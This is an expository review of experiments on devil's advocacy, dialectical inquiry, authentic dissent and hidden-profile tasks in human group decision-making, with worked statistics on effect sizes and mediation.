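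*Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) repeated the comparison with fast-rising middle managers who worked on strategic planning. The managers used the procedures more than once. Groups using either conflict procedure again made better decisions than consensus groups. Members of the conflict groups reported rethinking their assumptions more, but accepted the group's decision less. This time the researchers found no difference between devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry. With practice, groups made better decisions in less time, and their members reacted to the procedures more favourably.

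Some of the gain seems to come from making better use of what members already know. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, compared the work of each four-person group with what its members could do alone. Groups using either conflict procedure made better recommendations than their average member, and even than their best member. Consensus groups showed no significant gain over their average member.

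Lower acceptance is a problem because people may carry out a decision badly if they don't believe in it. It matters less when a planning team only advises a director who makes the decision than when the team's members must carry out the plan themselves. The managers' reactions improved over time, which suggests that some of the discomfort comes from being new to the procedure.

A weakness of all three experiments is that none tested whether the plans would work. The judges may have recognized good plans, but they may also have rewarded careful argument, which two pairs are well placed to produce after attacking each other's assumptions.

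### Letting a business game keep score

Chanin and Shapiro used a computer game instead of judges. They put 200 final-year students into 51 teams, each running a manufacturing firm that competed with others for three simulated years. Every team had a president and three vice-presidents.

In the dialectical teams, each vice-president first prepared a plan alone, using the same data as the others but different assumptions. The team then had up to 12 minutes to present the three plans, 12 to discuss them, 6 to agree on a set of assumptions and 45 to make the final decision. In the devil's advocacy teams, members prepared a plan, presented it at a management briefing, heard criticism and wrote a final version. Control teams could work however they liked.

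The dialectical teams earned an average return on investment of 14.36 per cent, compared with 12.2 per cent for the control teams. Average profits were $438,000 in the control teams, $808,000 in the devil's advocacy teams and at least $1 million in the dialectical teams. The devil's advocacy teams fell between the other two groups on many measures, but their differences from those groups were not consistently significant. The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 51 teams would suggest, because the researchers assigned each procedure to two whole classes, and two unusually keen classes could have produced much of the difference.

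*The Boundaries Extended* (Chanin and Simko, 1991) repeated the 1986 design with the same game, using 16 groups of students and 8 groups of managers. The dialectical groups spent more on factories and research than the others. Chanin and Simko took this as a sign of long-term thinking, although a firm can also invest too much. Participants were more satisfied with both conflict procedures than with consensus, the opposite of the 1986 result, and many found the debates exhilarating. This result needs caution because each condition had only two groups of managers, but it shows that people don't always dislike structured conflict.

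### What the pooled experiments show

By the late 1980s researchers had many small experiments with conflicting results. A *meta-analysis* combines such experiments by putting their results on a common scale. One common measure is the standardised difference between two averages,

$$d = \frac{M_{\text{critic}} - M_{\text{expert}}}{s}.$$

Here $M_{\text{critic}}$ is the average score of people who received a critique, $M_{\text{expert}}$ is the average for people who received only an expert's advice, and $s$ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely scores spread within each condition. If plans average 65 points with a critique and 60 without, and $s$ is 10, then $d$ is 0.5. If the scores also follow a bell curve, about 69 per cent of plans made with a critique are better than the average plan made without one. The analyst calculates $d$ for every experiment and averages the results,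 usually giving more weight to larger experiments.

Meta-analysis can change the conclusions drawn from a whole literature. With ten groups in each condition, an experimenter would get a statistically significant result less than one time in five, even if the true effect were 0.5 standard deviations. A reviewer who only counted significant results would record most such experiments as failures. In *A meta-analysis on the comparative effectiveness of devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry*, Schwenk (1989) applied the method to the dispute between the two procedures and reached different conclusions from an earlier conventional review.

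Schwenk published a second meta-analysis in *Organizational Behavior and Human Decision Processes* in 1990. De Dreu and Weingart summarise it as showing that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements than individuals who were not. Many participants in the early experiments read a critique alone and then made a prediction or wrote a plan. Their results show that criticism can improve one person's judgement, but a group must also handle the criticism without quarrelling or ignoring it.

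The case for dialectical inquiry is less settled. Valacich and Schwenk (1995), in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects on face-to-face and computer-mediated group decision*, say that past research had found both dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy better than expert advice given without any conflict. Several of the experiments already described support dialectical inquiry less strongly. In his 2019 review, Fjermestad concludes that case and field studies support dialectical inquiry, while experiments favour devil's advocacy. He also finds that results depend on whether participants take an active or a passive part. This may explain much of the disagreement, because executives in a field study can question a counter-plan and borrow from it, whereas a student reading one alone only gets a second opinion.

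### Computers, carping and a murder mystery

In Valacich and Schwenk's experiment, groups solved a case problem either face to face or through computers. Groups that received devil's advocacy considered more alternatives and chose a better recommendation than groups that received dialectical inquiry or an expert's advice. Groups working through computers also considered more alternatives than face-to-face groups, but needed more rounds of voting to agree. They were more satisfied with the process and no more or less satisfied with the decision.

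The tone of the criticism matters too. *Structuring conflict in individual, face-to-face, and computer-mediated group decision making* (1995) compared an objective critique with an emotional, "carping" one, both written as a consultant's report. Participants made better decisions after the objective critique. Face-to-face groups that received the carping critique considered the fewest alternatives and reached the worst solutions, but they agreed in the fewest rounds of voting, perhaps because they were united by their irritation with the critic.

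In most of these experiments, the critic was a document or a pair of people reviewing another pair's plan. In *Uncovering hidden profiles*, Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013) instead made one group member the critic, which is probably the version managers have in mind. Their groups had to solve a murder mystery, a hidden profile task in which members held different clues. Roberto explains in *Devil's Advocates* (2012) that the researchers told the appointed member to question assumptions, probe lines of thinking and encourage the others to think differently.

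Groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that discussed the case freely. The case was a mystery with a correct answer, so this is evidence about accuracy, unlike judges' ratings of a business plan. But the groups with an advocate also had more relationship conflict, which Waddell and colleagues warn could make even a good decision harder to carry out. They recommend the technique only for teams used to constructive criticism, and expect it to help less when the clues are harder to piece together.

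It isn't clear how the advocates helped, because the researchers did not observe them. They may have attacked the favourite suspect or asked whether anyone knew something else. Roberto says that in his other research, devil's advocates were more effective when they got people to explore new options than when they only criticised existing ones. In the prediction experiments, however, criticism worked better than offering an alternative. The two kinds of task may call for different critics, because a person predicting from three cues already has all the information, while a group whose clues are scattered among its members needs a reason to keep looking.

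### Does the conflict do the work?

A group with a devil's advocate usually differs from its control group in more ways than the criticism. It also has to follow a procedure and write down its assumptions, and it may spend longer on the problem. Any of these differences could improve its decision even if nobody disagreed.

Chanin and Shapiro's business game is especially open to this objection. They ranked the dialectical procedure as highly structured, devil's advocacy as moderately structured and the control teams' method as barely structured, and the teams' results tended to follow the same order. The control teams were also more loosely organised, while the others had formal departments. The other teams may therefore have earned more profit because they were better organised. Waddell and colleagues likewise compared their advocates with free discussion, and a member told to chair the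 meeting and collect everyone's clues might have helped just as much.

Extra time looks like a weaker explanation. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance* (Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, 1994) offers some support for it. Among its 25 groups, those using devil's advocacy produced better assumptions than those using dialectical inquiry, but also took longer over their plans. The longer meetings did not help everyone, since devil's advocacy led to worse recommendations when members tended to think about problems in simple terms. But in the experiment with middle managers, groups made better decisions with practice while spending less time on them. *Virtual Group Strategic Decision Making Using Structured Conflict and Consensus Approaches* (Fjermestad, 2005) found that groups meeting online needed significantly more time for dialectical inquiry than for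 a consensus approach, with no difference in effectiveness.

That online experiment is harder to reconcile with the view that conflict itself produces the benefit. Both kinds of group had an approach to follow, and the groups with built-in disagreement did no better, although their members thought they had examined the problem more deeply. However, Simko reports that in Chanin and Shapiro's business games, dialectical groups outperformed groups using the nominal group technique and a simplified Delphi method. Both methods are structured ways of collecting members' ideas or estimates without a debate, so structure alone can't account for that result.

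In the simulated shop, some students received an expert's plan with a critique, and others received the plan with a counter-plan. The critique led to higher profits, so having a second text to read doesn't alone explain its benefit. In the carping experiment, everyone with a critic received a written report, and changing the report's tone changed the quality of the decisions. The content and tone of an objection therefore both matter, at least when the objection is written.

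For groups that argue face to face, the decisive comparison would be with a consensus group that splits into pairs, writes out its assumptions and reviews them for just as long, but has no duty to oppose them. The experiments on business cases lack this comparison, so they support the whole package of procedure and criticism rather than criticism alone. The omission may not matter to a manager choosing between that package and an ordinary meeting, but it is a serious gap for a theory of how disagreement corrects errors.

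Simko tested a variant of dialectical inquiry that bears on whether advocates must believe their case. In his *dialectical exchange*, each half of a group prepares a plan, then argues for the other half's recommendations. In a business game played by undergraduates, MBA students and managers, groups using the exchange did better than consensus groups and about as well as groups using ordinary dialectical inquiry, with significantly less perceived conflict. People could evidently argue usefully for a plan they had not chosen, but the people who had prepared it were present and could object if the case for it went wrong.

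## Experiments that compare appointed critics with real dissenters

Researchers in the business experiments compared appointed critics with expert advice, with consensus meetings and with each other, but not with people who really disagreed. They could show that a critic was better than no critic, but not whether a sincere one would have been better still. Charlan Nemeth, who had doubted the value of devil's advocates for years, began to test this at Berkeley in 1998. She kept the objection the same and changed only what listeners believed about the person making it.

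### The same arguments under two labels

Nemeth's first experiment was the compensation case described in Spirituality & Health. Participants read scripted arguments from a dissenter who seemed either sincere or appointed. Four people sat at a table with partitions between them and communicated only by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering in a personal injury case, choosing from eight bands that rose in steps of $75,000 to "over $525,000". Nemeth knew from earlier trials that people would favour a low award, and every participant started below $150,000.

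On the first ballot, two of each participant's three supposed colleagues also favoured a low award. The third, person B, either agreed with them or favoured a high award.

Participants who faced the apparently sincere B listed the most thoughts of their own, and these covered both sides of the case. Participants who faced the devil's advocate listed more thoughts in favour of the low award they had already chosen. Psychologists call this *bolstering*, which means strengthening one's first view instead of reconsidering it. This is worse than no effect, because a manager who appoints a devil's advocate to help colleagues see the weak points of their plan may instead lead them to find more reasons to support it.

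The extra thoughts could have a less worrying explanation. People who know that a colleague is playing a part may assume that they are expected to argue back, as in a school debate. They would then write down defences of the low award without becoming more confident in it. A list of thoughts doesn't show whether their confidence changed.

### An advocate who believes the objection

In the first experiment, nobody knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, therefore compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate. In one condition, the group again did not know the advocate's own view. In another, the group knew that she agreed with the majority she was arguing against. In the third, the group knew that she already held the view that the experimenter asked her to argue.

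Groups of four discussed a management problem by computer for eight rounds. In all four conditions an accomplice played the dissenter and typed the same prepared comments. Afterwards, each participant wrote down as many solutions as possible, and the researchers counted the solutions and rated their quality. Solutions are closer to what a manager needs than a list of thoughts, because the group could use a good solution.

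People who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and more creative ones, than people who faced any of the advocates. The three kinds of advocate did not differ on any measure, although Nemeth says almost everybody had expected the advocate's real opinion to matter.

The most informative comparison is between the sincere dissenter and the advocate who believed her own case. Both held the same view and used the same words, and the group knew what each believed. The only difference was that the experimenter had asked the advocate to play a role. So the benefit can't have come simply from knowing that someone in the group disagreed.

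Nemeth suggests that people who object unprompted show courage and conviction, and that an assigned role hides these qualities even when the speaker believes what she is saying. She also suggests that nobody can argue properly with someone who is pretending. This explanation fits the advocate who privately agreed with the majority, but not the one who believed her case, because she held a real view that others could try to change.

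As in the older experiments on minorities, even the "sincere" dissenters followed a script, so Nemeth's results are about apparent sincerity. The benefit would depend entirely on whether the group believed the critic was sincere, even if the group was wrong.

### What groups choose to read next

Nemeth measured what individuals thought or wrote after a scripted exchange. Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey instead studied groups whose members had formed their own opinions. In *Productive conflict in group decision making*, 201 employees and managers worked in 67 groups of three. In some groups, all three members had individually chosen the same option beforehand. In others, two members preferred one option and the third preferred another. Some groups of each kind used devil's advocacy and others did not.

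The outcome measured was bias in the search for information. Suppose a group leans towards a plan and can choose from six articles for it and six against. If the group requests five supporting articles and two opposing ones, its bias towards its own side is three. If it requests three of each, it has no bias.

Devil's advocacy reduced this bias, but by less than real disagreement did. Frey and Schulz-Hardt (2001) report this in *Confirmation bias in group information seeking and its implications for decision making*, a summary of their research on groups of two to seven people. Nemeth's findings were less favorable to devil's advocacy, since the advocates apparently made people defend their first opinion.

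Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues identified confidence as an important *mediator*, a step through which disagreement affects the search. Let $a$ be the change in a group's confidence when its members really disagree, and let $b$ be the change in bias that goes with each extra point of confidence, comparing groups with the same amount of disagreement. The part of the effect that runs through confidence is then

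$$\text{indirect effect} = a \times b.$$

With invented figures, if disagreement lowers confidence by two points, and each point of confidence goes with half an extra supporting article, then disagreement reduces the bias by one article by lowering confidence. The least reliable part of this estimate is $b$, the link between confidence and bias, because researchers can decide which groups contain disagreement but usually only measure confidence. Something else, such as hearing a good counterargument, might lower both confidence and bias.

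Schulz-Hardt, Frey and Lüthgens found that the more members had chosen the same option before the discussion, the more strongly the group preferred information supporting it. They found the same pattern among managers, and traced it to the greater commitment and confidence of like-minded groups. In *Biased information search in homogeneous groups*, Kerschreiter, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues (2008) found that moderately confident groups could search for information even-handedly, and looked for counterarguments when preparing to defend their position, but highly confident groups searched one-sidedly whatever task they expected.

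There is a good reason why an appointed critic should dent a group's confidence less. Suppose that two options are equally likely to be the better one, and that each of three members independently picks the better one 70 per cent of the time. If all three pick the same option, the probability that they are right is

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3}\approx 0.93.$$

If two pick it and the third picks the other, the probability is

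$$\frac{0.7^2\times 0.3}{0.7^2\times 0.3+0.3^2\times 0.7}=0.70.$$

Now suppose all three agree and the chair tells one of them to object. The probability stays at 93 per cent unless the objection contains something the others had not considered. An appointed critic offers only arguments, while a real dissenter also shows that someone who examined the question reached a different answer. Groups are therefore partly right to give a devil's advocate less weight.

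### Sticking with a losing investment

Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2009), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, used much the same design to study a different failing, the tendency to continue a losing course of action or even put more into it. Participants first said individually how they would divide money between two alternatives. The researchers used these answers to form groups of three whose members either agreed or disagreed, and appointed a devil's advocate in some groups of each kind. The groups then made a series of decisions.

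Greitemeyer and his colleagues report that escalation fell in groups that had both real disagreement and a devil's advocate. They report no such reduction for either kind of dissent alone. This suggests that role-played criticism can be useful in a group that already disagrees.

The advocate may have kept the disagreement going. In a group of three, two people can outvote the third on the first decision and then stop listening. An appointed critic has to argue against the investment at each decision, and the member who doubted it from the start may find it easier to support that argument than to start it. The design doesn't test this explanation, but it would explain why the advocate worked only when members really disagreed.

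Less escalation is an improvement only when the facts favour stopping, and Greitemeyer and colleagues treat the rationality of the groups' behaviour as a matter for discussion. If a firm has already lost $3 million on a product, and its next million would return $1.2 million there but $1.1 million elsewhere, it should continue with the product, because the $3 million is lost either way. A group that pulls out because its devil's advocate keeps mentioning that loss also makes a mistake.

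### Telling the whole group to criticise

A leader can also ask for criticism without assigning anyone the role of critic. Nemeth, Personnaz and colleagues tested this in *The Liberating Role of Conflict in Group Creativity* with 52 groups of five in California and 39 in Paris. Each group had twenty minutes to think of as many good solutions as it could to traffic congestion in its region. One member wrote down the ideas and did not join the discussion.

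Some groups received no further instructions. Others received the usual rules of *brainstorming*, in which people produce ideas by saying whatever comes to mind and nobody criticises. A third set received the same rules, except that the rule against criticism was replaced with the advice that they "SHOULD debate and even criticize each other's ideas". After the discussion, members individually wrote down ideas they had kept to themselves and any new ones.

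| Average number of ideas | No further instructions | Told not to criticise | Told to debate and criticise |
|---|---|---|---|
| From each group, United States | 19.78 | 23.65 | 24.82 |
| From each group, France | 15.50 | 18.29 | 21.00 |
| From each member afterwards, United States | 0.92 | 1.68 | 2.06 |
| From each member afterwards, France | 1.75 | 1.38 | 1.29 |

In both countries, groups encouraged to criticize each other's ideas produced significantly more ideas than groups given no further instructions. The difference was large in the American sample, at roughly 0.8 standard deviations. Criticism evidently did not silence people, as the inventors of brainstorming had feared it would.

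The advantage over ordinary brainstorming is much less certain. The two sets of groups did not differ significantly in the number of ideas they produced together, in either country or in both combined. Nemeth and colleagues found a significant difference only in a combined score, which added a quarter of the group's ideas to each member's own later ideas. They analysed the members as separate cases, although all four people in a group had the same amount added to their scores. This makes the sample look larger than it is, so the evidence is weaker than the reported significance suggests. Among French members, those from the brainstorming groups even added slightly more ideas afterwards.

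The researchers counted ideas without judging how good they were. It is also unclear whether conflict produced the extra ideas. Nemeth and her colleagues prefer the explanation that competing views stimulate thought, but they also suggest that permission to criticise makes people less afraid of being judged, or that people find it liberating to break a rule of politeness. If either of these last two explanations is right, the instruction could help groups even if their members hardly disagree.

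Nemeth and her colleagues explicitly exclude debate in which somebody plays a role. Members who receive a general invitation to criticise can attack only the ideas they actually dislike. The experimenter asked for their criticism, as with the devil's advocate, but each member could still decide what to say.

### Does assigned dissent fail because nobody believes it?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie make the fullest version of this argument in *Book Extract*, a passage from their 2015 book *Wiser*. They argue that group members know devil's advocacy is a kind of exercise and discount insincere arguments. The advocate also may not press very hard, because an advocate has done the job even if the group refutes every objection, while a genuine dissenter wants to change the decision. They conclude that if devil's advocacy works, it will be because the dissenter means what she says.

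They do see advantages in appointing a critic. Someone assigned to object doesn't risk disapproval for doing so, and can reveal facts that contradict the apparent consensus. But they would prefer leaders to form groups from people who sincerely favour different solutions. O'Connor and Nemeth (2019), in *Better Than Individuals?*, likewise hold that dissent should be authentic to stimulate divergent thinking, though they don't think the dissenter has to be right or even valued by the group.

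Nemeth's scripted experiments are the best evidence that listeners discount an appointed critic. Because the arguments were identical, any difference in the responses must come from what people thought of the speaker. In one condition, however, the group knew that the devil's advocate meant what she said, yet she did no better than the insincere advocates. This contradicts Sunstein and Hastie's conclusion. The calculation about three members' votes can't explain the result either, because the group learned from her, just as it did from the sincere dissenter, that a member disagreed.

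The assignment itself may spoil the effect. People may reason that the advocate would not have spoken up unless the experimenter had asked, and conclude that she doesn't care very much. The effect would then depend on willingness to object without being told to, rather than on belief. Alternatively, the three kinds of advocate may have differed, but the experiment was too small to show it. With 20 people in each condition, for instance, an experiment would miss a true difference of half a standard deviation about two times in three. Nemeth's article gives the direction of her results but not their size, so her finding of "no difference" among the advocates deserves less weight than her finding that the sincere dissenter did better.

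A case that Nemeth mentions makes the strict form of the first possibility harder to accept. After the Catholic Church had abolished the traditional devil's advocate, it invited the writer Christopher Hitchens, a fierce critic of Mother Teresa, to argue against making her a saint. The Church decided that his argument was irrelevant, but Nemeth suspects that it led to better scrutiny of the evidence. She calls this authentic dissent, even though the Church asked for it. The important difference may be between asking people for their own opinion and asking them to act a part. An organisation could then ask for dissent without ruining it, if it asked people who already had doubts.

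The claim that advocates don't try hard enough is plausible, but Nemeth's experiments cannot test it because her script made the advocate and the sincere dissenter argue the same case with the same persistence. In an ordinary meeting, a half-hearted advocate might do worse than hers, while one who had spent a week studying the plan might do much better than a dissenter with a vague unease. Greitemeyer and colleagues and Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues let groups argue for themselves, but any lack of effort by the advocates came with a lack of belief, so these studies can't separate the two effects. The real dissenters in those groups had also worked out reasons for preferring something else, which an advocate appointed on the spot has not had time to do.

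Sunstein and Hastie also make an exception for *red teams*, groups assigned to defeat a plan or make the strongest case against it. They recommend these teams and say that even an artificial assignment can bring substantial improvements if more than one person receives it. They suggest that several dissenters make an objection look more valid, but two people acting on instructions are no better evidence of real doubt than one. A simpler explanation is that a team has more time and ideas, and often something to gain from finding a flaw. Security specialists hired to break into a company's computer systems, for example, don't have to believe beforehand that they will succeed. Nemeth remains sceptical, arguing that such exercises often lack authenticity.

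The five experiments also measured accuracy only indirectly, if at all. Researchers recorded the number of thoughts, solutions, requests for information and ideas about traffic, and the amount of money put into a losing investment. They did not test whether groups with a sincere dissenter found the right answer more often than groups with an appointed one. Assigned critics did well in some studies that measured judgement more directly. Waddell and colleagues' appointed advocates helped groups solve a murder mystery, and De Dreu and Weingart cite Schwenk's pooled finding that individuals exposed to a devil's advocate made better judgements. The five experiments suggest that devil's advocates are less effective than real dissenters at making people think, but they don't show that devil's advocates are useless.

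Klocke (2007), in *How to Improve Decision Making in Small Groups*, tested training as another substitute for real dissent. He taught groups about one of two common biases, towards facts that everybody already has or towards members' first preferences, and had them experience it in an exercise. The trained groups discussed more information and favoured their first preferences less, but their decisions were no better. Real disagreement improved the decisions of untrained groups. It made members exchange information in a more one-sided way, as each argued for a favourite, but they individually judged the information they heard more fairly. Better decisions were associated with this fairer judgement but not with the quality of the exchange.

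## Experiments with information scattered across the group

The best evidence on accuracy comes from hidden-profile tasks such as the pilot selection. Researchers know the right answer in advance, and they can make a group disagree without any member starting with that answer. They can therefore separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of having a member who is right, which often occur together in meetings.

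### An easy problem that groups get wrong

In the pilot-selection task, every member's sheet made the best candidate, C, look worse than the three rivals because of how the experimenters divided the facts:

| Candidate | Facts on all three sheets | Facts on one sheet only |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and D, each | 4 good | 6 bad, two per member |
| C | 1 good, 3 bad | 6 good, two per member |

Suppose members score each option by subtracting its bad points from its good ones. On every sheet, each rival scores 2 and C scores 0. If one colleague recites everything on a second sheet, the listener learns two more good points about C and two more bad points about each rival. C now scores 2 and the rivals score 0, so two of the three sheets are enough to put C ahead.

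Groups usually still fail to choose C, partly because members negotiate from their first preferences. They say whom they favour, look for a majority or a compromise, and stop before they have shared many facts. If nobody favours C at the start, negotiating between their favourites cannot lead them to C.

The other obstacle is that members who do discuss facts mostly discuss unhelpful ones. A fact that everybody knows has more chances to come up. If each person who knows a fact mentions it with probability $p$, independently of the others, then a fact that only one person knows comes up with probability $p$, and a fact that all three know comes up with probability

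$$1-(1-p)^3.$$

With $p = 0.4$, these probabilities are 40 and 78 per cent, even if nobody deliberately withholds a fact. People also tend to mention facts that support their favourite, partly because others expect them to argue for it. The facts that would help C are less likely to come up for both reasons, since only one person knows each of them and it usually weakens the case for that person's favourite. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues coded videotapes of their groups and found that members had mentioned 79 per cent of the shared facts but only 55 per cent of the unshared ones.

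Sharing every fact might not be enough for a group to find the best option. In *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people individual information about a personnel decision and then the record of a discussion in which every fact came out. The readers still hardly ever solved the hidden profile. People tend to find a fact more relevant and believable when it supports what they already prefer.

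### Student elections and a professorship

The original hidden-profile experiment also tested the effect of disagreement. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose among three candidates for student body president. Candidate A had eight good points, four neutral and four bad. B and C each had four good, eight neutral and four bad. When every member read the full profiles, 83 per cent of groups chose A, compared with 18 per cent when each member saw only two of A's eight good points.

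Some of the groups with scattered information received sheets that made B look best to all four members. In other groups, two members' sheets favoured B and the other two members' sheets favoured C. Stasser and Titus expected this conflict to make the students exchange more facts and discover that A was best. But only 12 per cent of the conflict groups chose A, compared with 24 per cent of the groups whose sheets all favoured B. The difference was in the opposite direction to their prediction, though it was not statistically significant.

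Of the 56 groups that reached a decision, only one chose a candidate whom no member had preferred beforehand. Seven groups with scattered information chose A, and each included at least two members who already favoured A. Discussion mostly strengthened existing preferences. When all the sheets pointed to B, for example, support for B rose from 61 per cent of members before discussion to 75 per cent afterwards.

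This result is only weak evidence against disagreement, because the experiment barely tested it. Readers may not prefer the candidate that their sheet makes look attractive. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite a later calculation that at most 15 of the 57 groups started with the pattern of preferences that Stasser and Titus had intended. A two-against-two split may also work differently from a lone dissent, because everyone in the split has an ally.

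In *The dissemination of critical, unshared information in decision-making groups* (2001), Brodbeck, Kerschreiter and colleagues had groups of three choose among three candidates for a professorship, and compared the groups by their members' actual preferences. None of the groups whose members agreed beforehand chose the best candidate, compared with 5 per cent of groups with a single dissenter and 50 per cent of groups in which each member preferred a different candidate.

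The groups with a single dissenter talked for longer than the groups that agreed, and their members learned more from each other, whether or not the dissenter was right. Their decisions were hardly any better, though. The 50 per cent is also hard to interpret. If three people each prefer a different one of three candidates, one of them must prefer the best, so the figure could reflect either the greater disagreement in these groups or the presence of a member who was right.

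### When everyone who disagrees is wrong

The pilot-selection task has a fourth candidate so that three members can prefer A, B and D, and thus disagree completely, without anyone preferring C. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues gave students 25 minutes to study and memorise their sheets, asked whom they preferred, and used their answers to form groups of three. The students had to discuss the candidates from memory and reach a unanimous decision.

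| Before the discussion | Groups | Groups that chose C |
|---|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 28 | 2 (7 per cent) |
| Members disagreed, and all were wrong | 46 | 12 (26 per cent) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred C | 42 | 26 (62 per cent) |
| All three had read the full file | 19 | 19 (100 per cent) |

A three-way split did not help more than a two-to-one split. Groups with three different preferences brought up more facts, but they chose C 43 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for groups split two against one.

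The most surprising result, that twelve groups chose a candidate whom none of their members had wanted, is also the least secure. If disagreement among wrong preferences made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between 7 and 26 per cent would still arise by chance in about 4 per cent of such experiments ($p = .044$). If one more of the 28 agreeing groups had chosen C, the $p$-value would have been about .11, and the difference would not have been significant. The effect of having a member who preferred C is much firmer ($p = .001$).

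The experimenters also could not assign students to groups entirely at random. They formed agreeing groups whenever they could, because chance produces few of them, and they could include a supporter of C only when a student happened to prefer C. This probably matters little for the effect of disagreement among wrong preferences, since A, B and D looked equally good on the sheets and a student's choice among them is weak evidence of ability. It could matter more for the 62 per cent, because only about one student in nine chose C from a single sheet in the pretest, and such students may have been unusually independent or persuasive.

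The unanimity rule may also have helped dissenters. Under majority rule, two members who agreed could have outvoted the third within a minute, but here they had to keep talking until all three agreed.

### How wrong preferences led to the right candidate

To find out how disagreement had helped, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured how much each group said about C. They then checked whether disagreement still predicted the right choice once they took this talk into account. When they compared the agreeing groups with those in which everyone was wrong in different ways, the standardised coefficient for disagreement fell from 0.235 to 0.063 and was no longer significant. Multiplying the coefficients for the two links, from disagreement to talk about C and from that talk to choosing C, gives the size of the part that ran through the talk:

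$$\underbrace{0.235}_{\text{total effect}} \approx \underbrace{0.263 \times 0.652}_{\text{through talk about C}} + \underbrace{0.063}_{\text{the rest}}.$$

Groups whose members disagreed talked more about C (0.263), and groups that talked more about C were more likely to choose it (0.652). The extra talk accounts for nearly three quarters of disagreement's effect on choosing C, and for about the same share of the further gain from having a member who preferred C.

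A supporter of C had an obvious reason to make a group talk about C. Groups whose members preferred A, B and D probably talked about C because they talked more about everything. Groups with any disagreement discussed the candidates for 26 minutes on average and brought up 71 per cent of the facts, compared with 15 minutes and 54 per cent in groups that agreed. Four of the groups that agreed never mentioned any facts about C.

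Groups that disagreed were also less inclined to repeat shared facts and facts that suited the speaker's preference. But when the researchers analysed the amount of talk and its balance together, only the amount predicted how much a group said about C. They still think balance matters, because longer discussions alone had not improved decisions in several other hidden-profile experiments.

The analysis fits the proposed explanation but doesn't prove that talking about C led groups to choose it. The experimenters controlled who disagreed but not what the groups talked about, and a group that is already starting to favor C will naturally say more about it.

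The experiment gives less support to Moscovici's and Nemeth's theories, which predict that a minority will change the majority's thinking. In groups split two against one, the majority and the lone dissenter shared information in much the same way. The disagreement seems to have changed the whole conversation, though two people may be too few to feel like a majority.

### Disagreeing and being right

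Groups that initially agreed on a wrong candidate chose the right one, C, 7 per cent of the time. Groups with one supporter of C chose correctly 62 per cent of the time, a gain of 55 percentage points. Disagreement among wrong preferences produced 19 of these points, about a third, and having somebody prefer the right candidate produced the other 36. This split is uncertain, since the 95 per cent confidence interval for the 19 points runs from about 3 to 35.

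The results look different against the baseline in *Process gains in group decision making*, which estimates what a group could achieve without discussion by averaging the quality of its members' first decisions. This average is zero when nobody prefers C and 33 per cent when one member in three does. Against this baseline, discussion added 7 percentage points in groups that agreed, 26 in groups whose members preferred different wrong options, and 29 in groups with a supporter of C. Discussion therefore helped both kinds of disagreeing group about equally, and the supporter of C mainly gave the group a better starting point.

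Both calculations are valid. The first matters to a manager choosing whom to invite, because a member who is right makes success much more likely. Once the members are chosen, the second suggests that discussion is worthwhile even if all of them are wrong, provided they don't all agree.

Majority voting would have done badly here because C never had more than one supporter among the three members. At best, C would have tied when all three preferred different candidates. Discussion did better than voting because the members had facts that their votes did not reflect.

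The supporters of C won without knowing more than the other members. Their sheets, like everyone else's, made C look worse than its rivals, so they could not have proved their case when the discussion began. They were right partly by luck, and their groups found the proof only after others had shared what they knew.

### Later experiments

Klocke used a modified version of the pilot task in the experiment that also tested training. Of his 30 groups, 57 per cent chose C, and disagreement had no significant effect on decisions overall. The improvement among untrained groups comes from only ten groups, five that agreed and five that did not. It was significant only by a lenient standard (one-tailed $p < .10$), so it supports the earlier finding only weakly.

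Klocke's students may also have been surer of their choices than those in the earlier experiment. In that experiment, the three wrong candidates looked equally good on every sheet, so most students had little reason to insist on their choice. On Klocke's sheets, one wrong candidate had four good points and two bad ones, and the other two had two good and four bad. His students therefore had better reasons for their preferences, which may be why those who disagreed argued more one-sidedly. Disagreement may do less good when people are surer of themselves.

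The evidence that groups struggle with hidden profiles is much stronger than the evidence that disagreement helps them. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, in which groups with hidden profiles were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups whose members all had the full information. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* reports an experiment in which groups chose an inferior option most of the time, even with a financial incentive.

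Lu and colleagues also compared two measures of how well groups use their unique facts, according to *'I've Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!'* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021). Coverage is the extent to which a group pools these facts, and focus is the extent to which it concentrates its discussion on them. A group that mentions two unique facts and nothing else has excellent focus but very poor coverage. Coverage correlated 0.56 with decision quality, while focus correlated only 0.25. These correlations don't show that pooling facts caused the better decisions, but they are consistent with the videotapes, in which the amount of talk mattered more than its balance.

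Groups seem to share information least when they most need to. Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch's *Information Sharing and Team Performance* pooled 72 studies covering 4,795 groups and found that teams performed better when they shared more information, but shared less when members' knowledge overlapped less.

Delaying the statement of preferences can bring more facts into a discussion. Nicholson and colleagues describe an experiment in which people worked on a hidden profile with fictitious colleagues. Sixty-one per cent solved it when they did not know their colleagues' preferences, compared with 28 per cent when they did. Knowing the preferences hurt performance even when one colleague preferred the right option. In real groups, 40 per cent succeeded when members exchanged facts before preferences, compared with 7 per cent when preferences came first. A group may therefore improve its decisions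 considerably without finding a dissenter. But similar instructions reviewed by Klocke improved decisions in one study and not in another.

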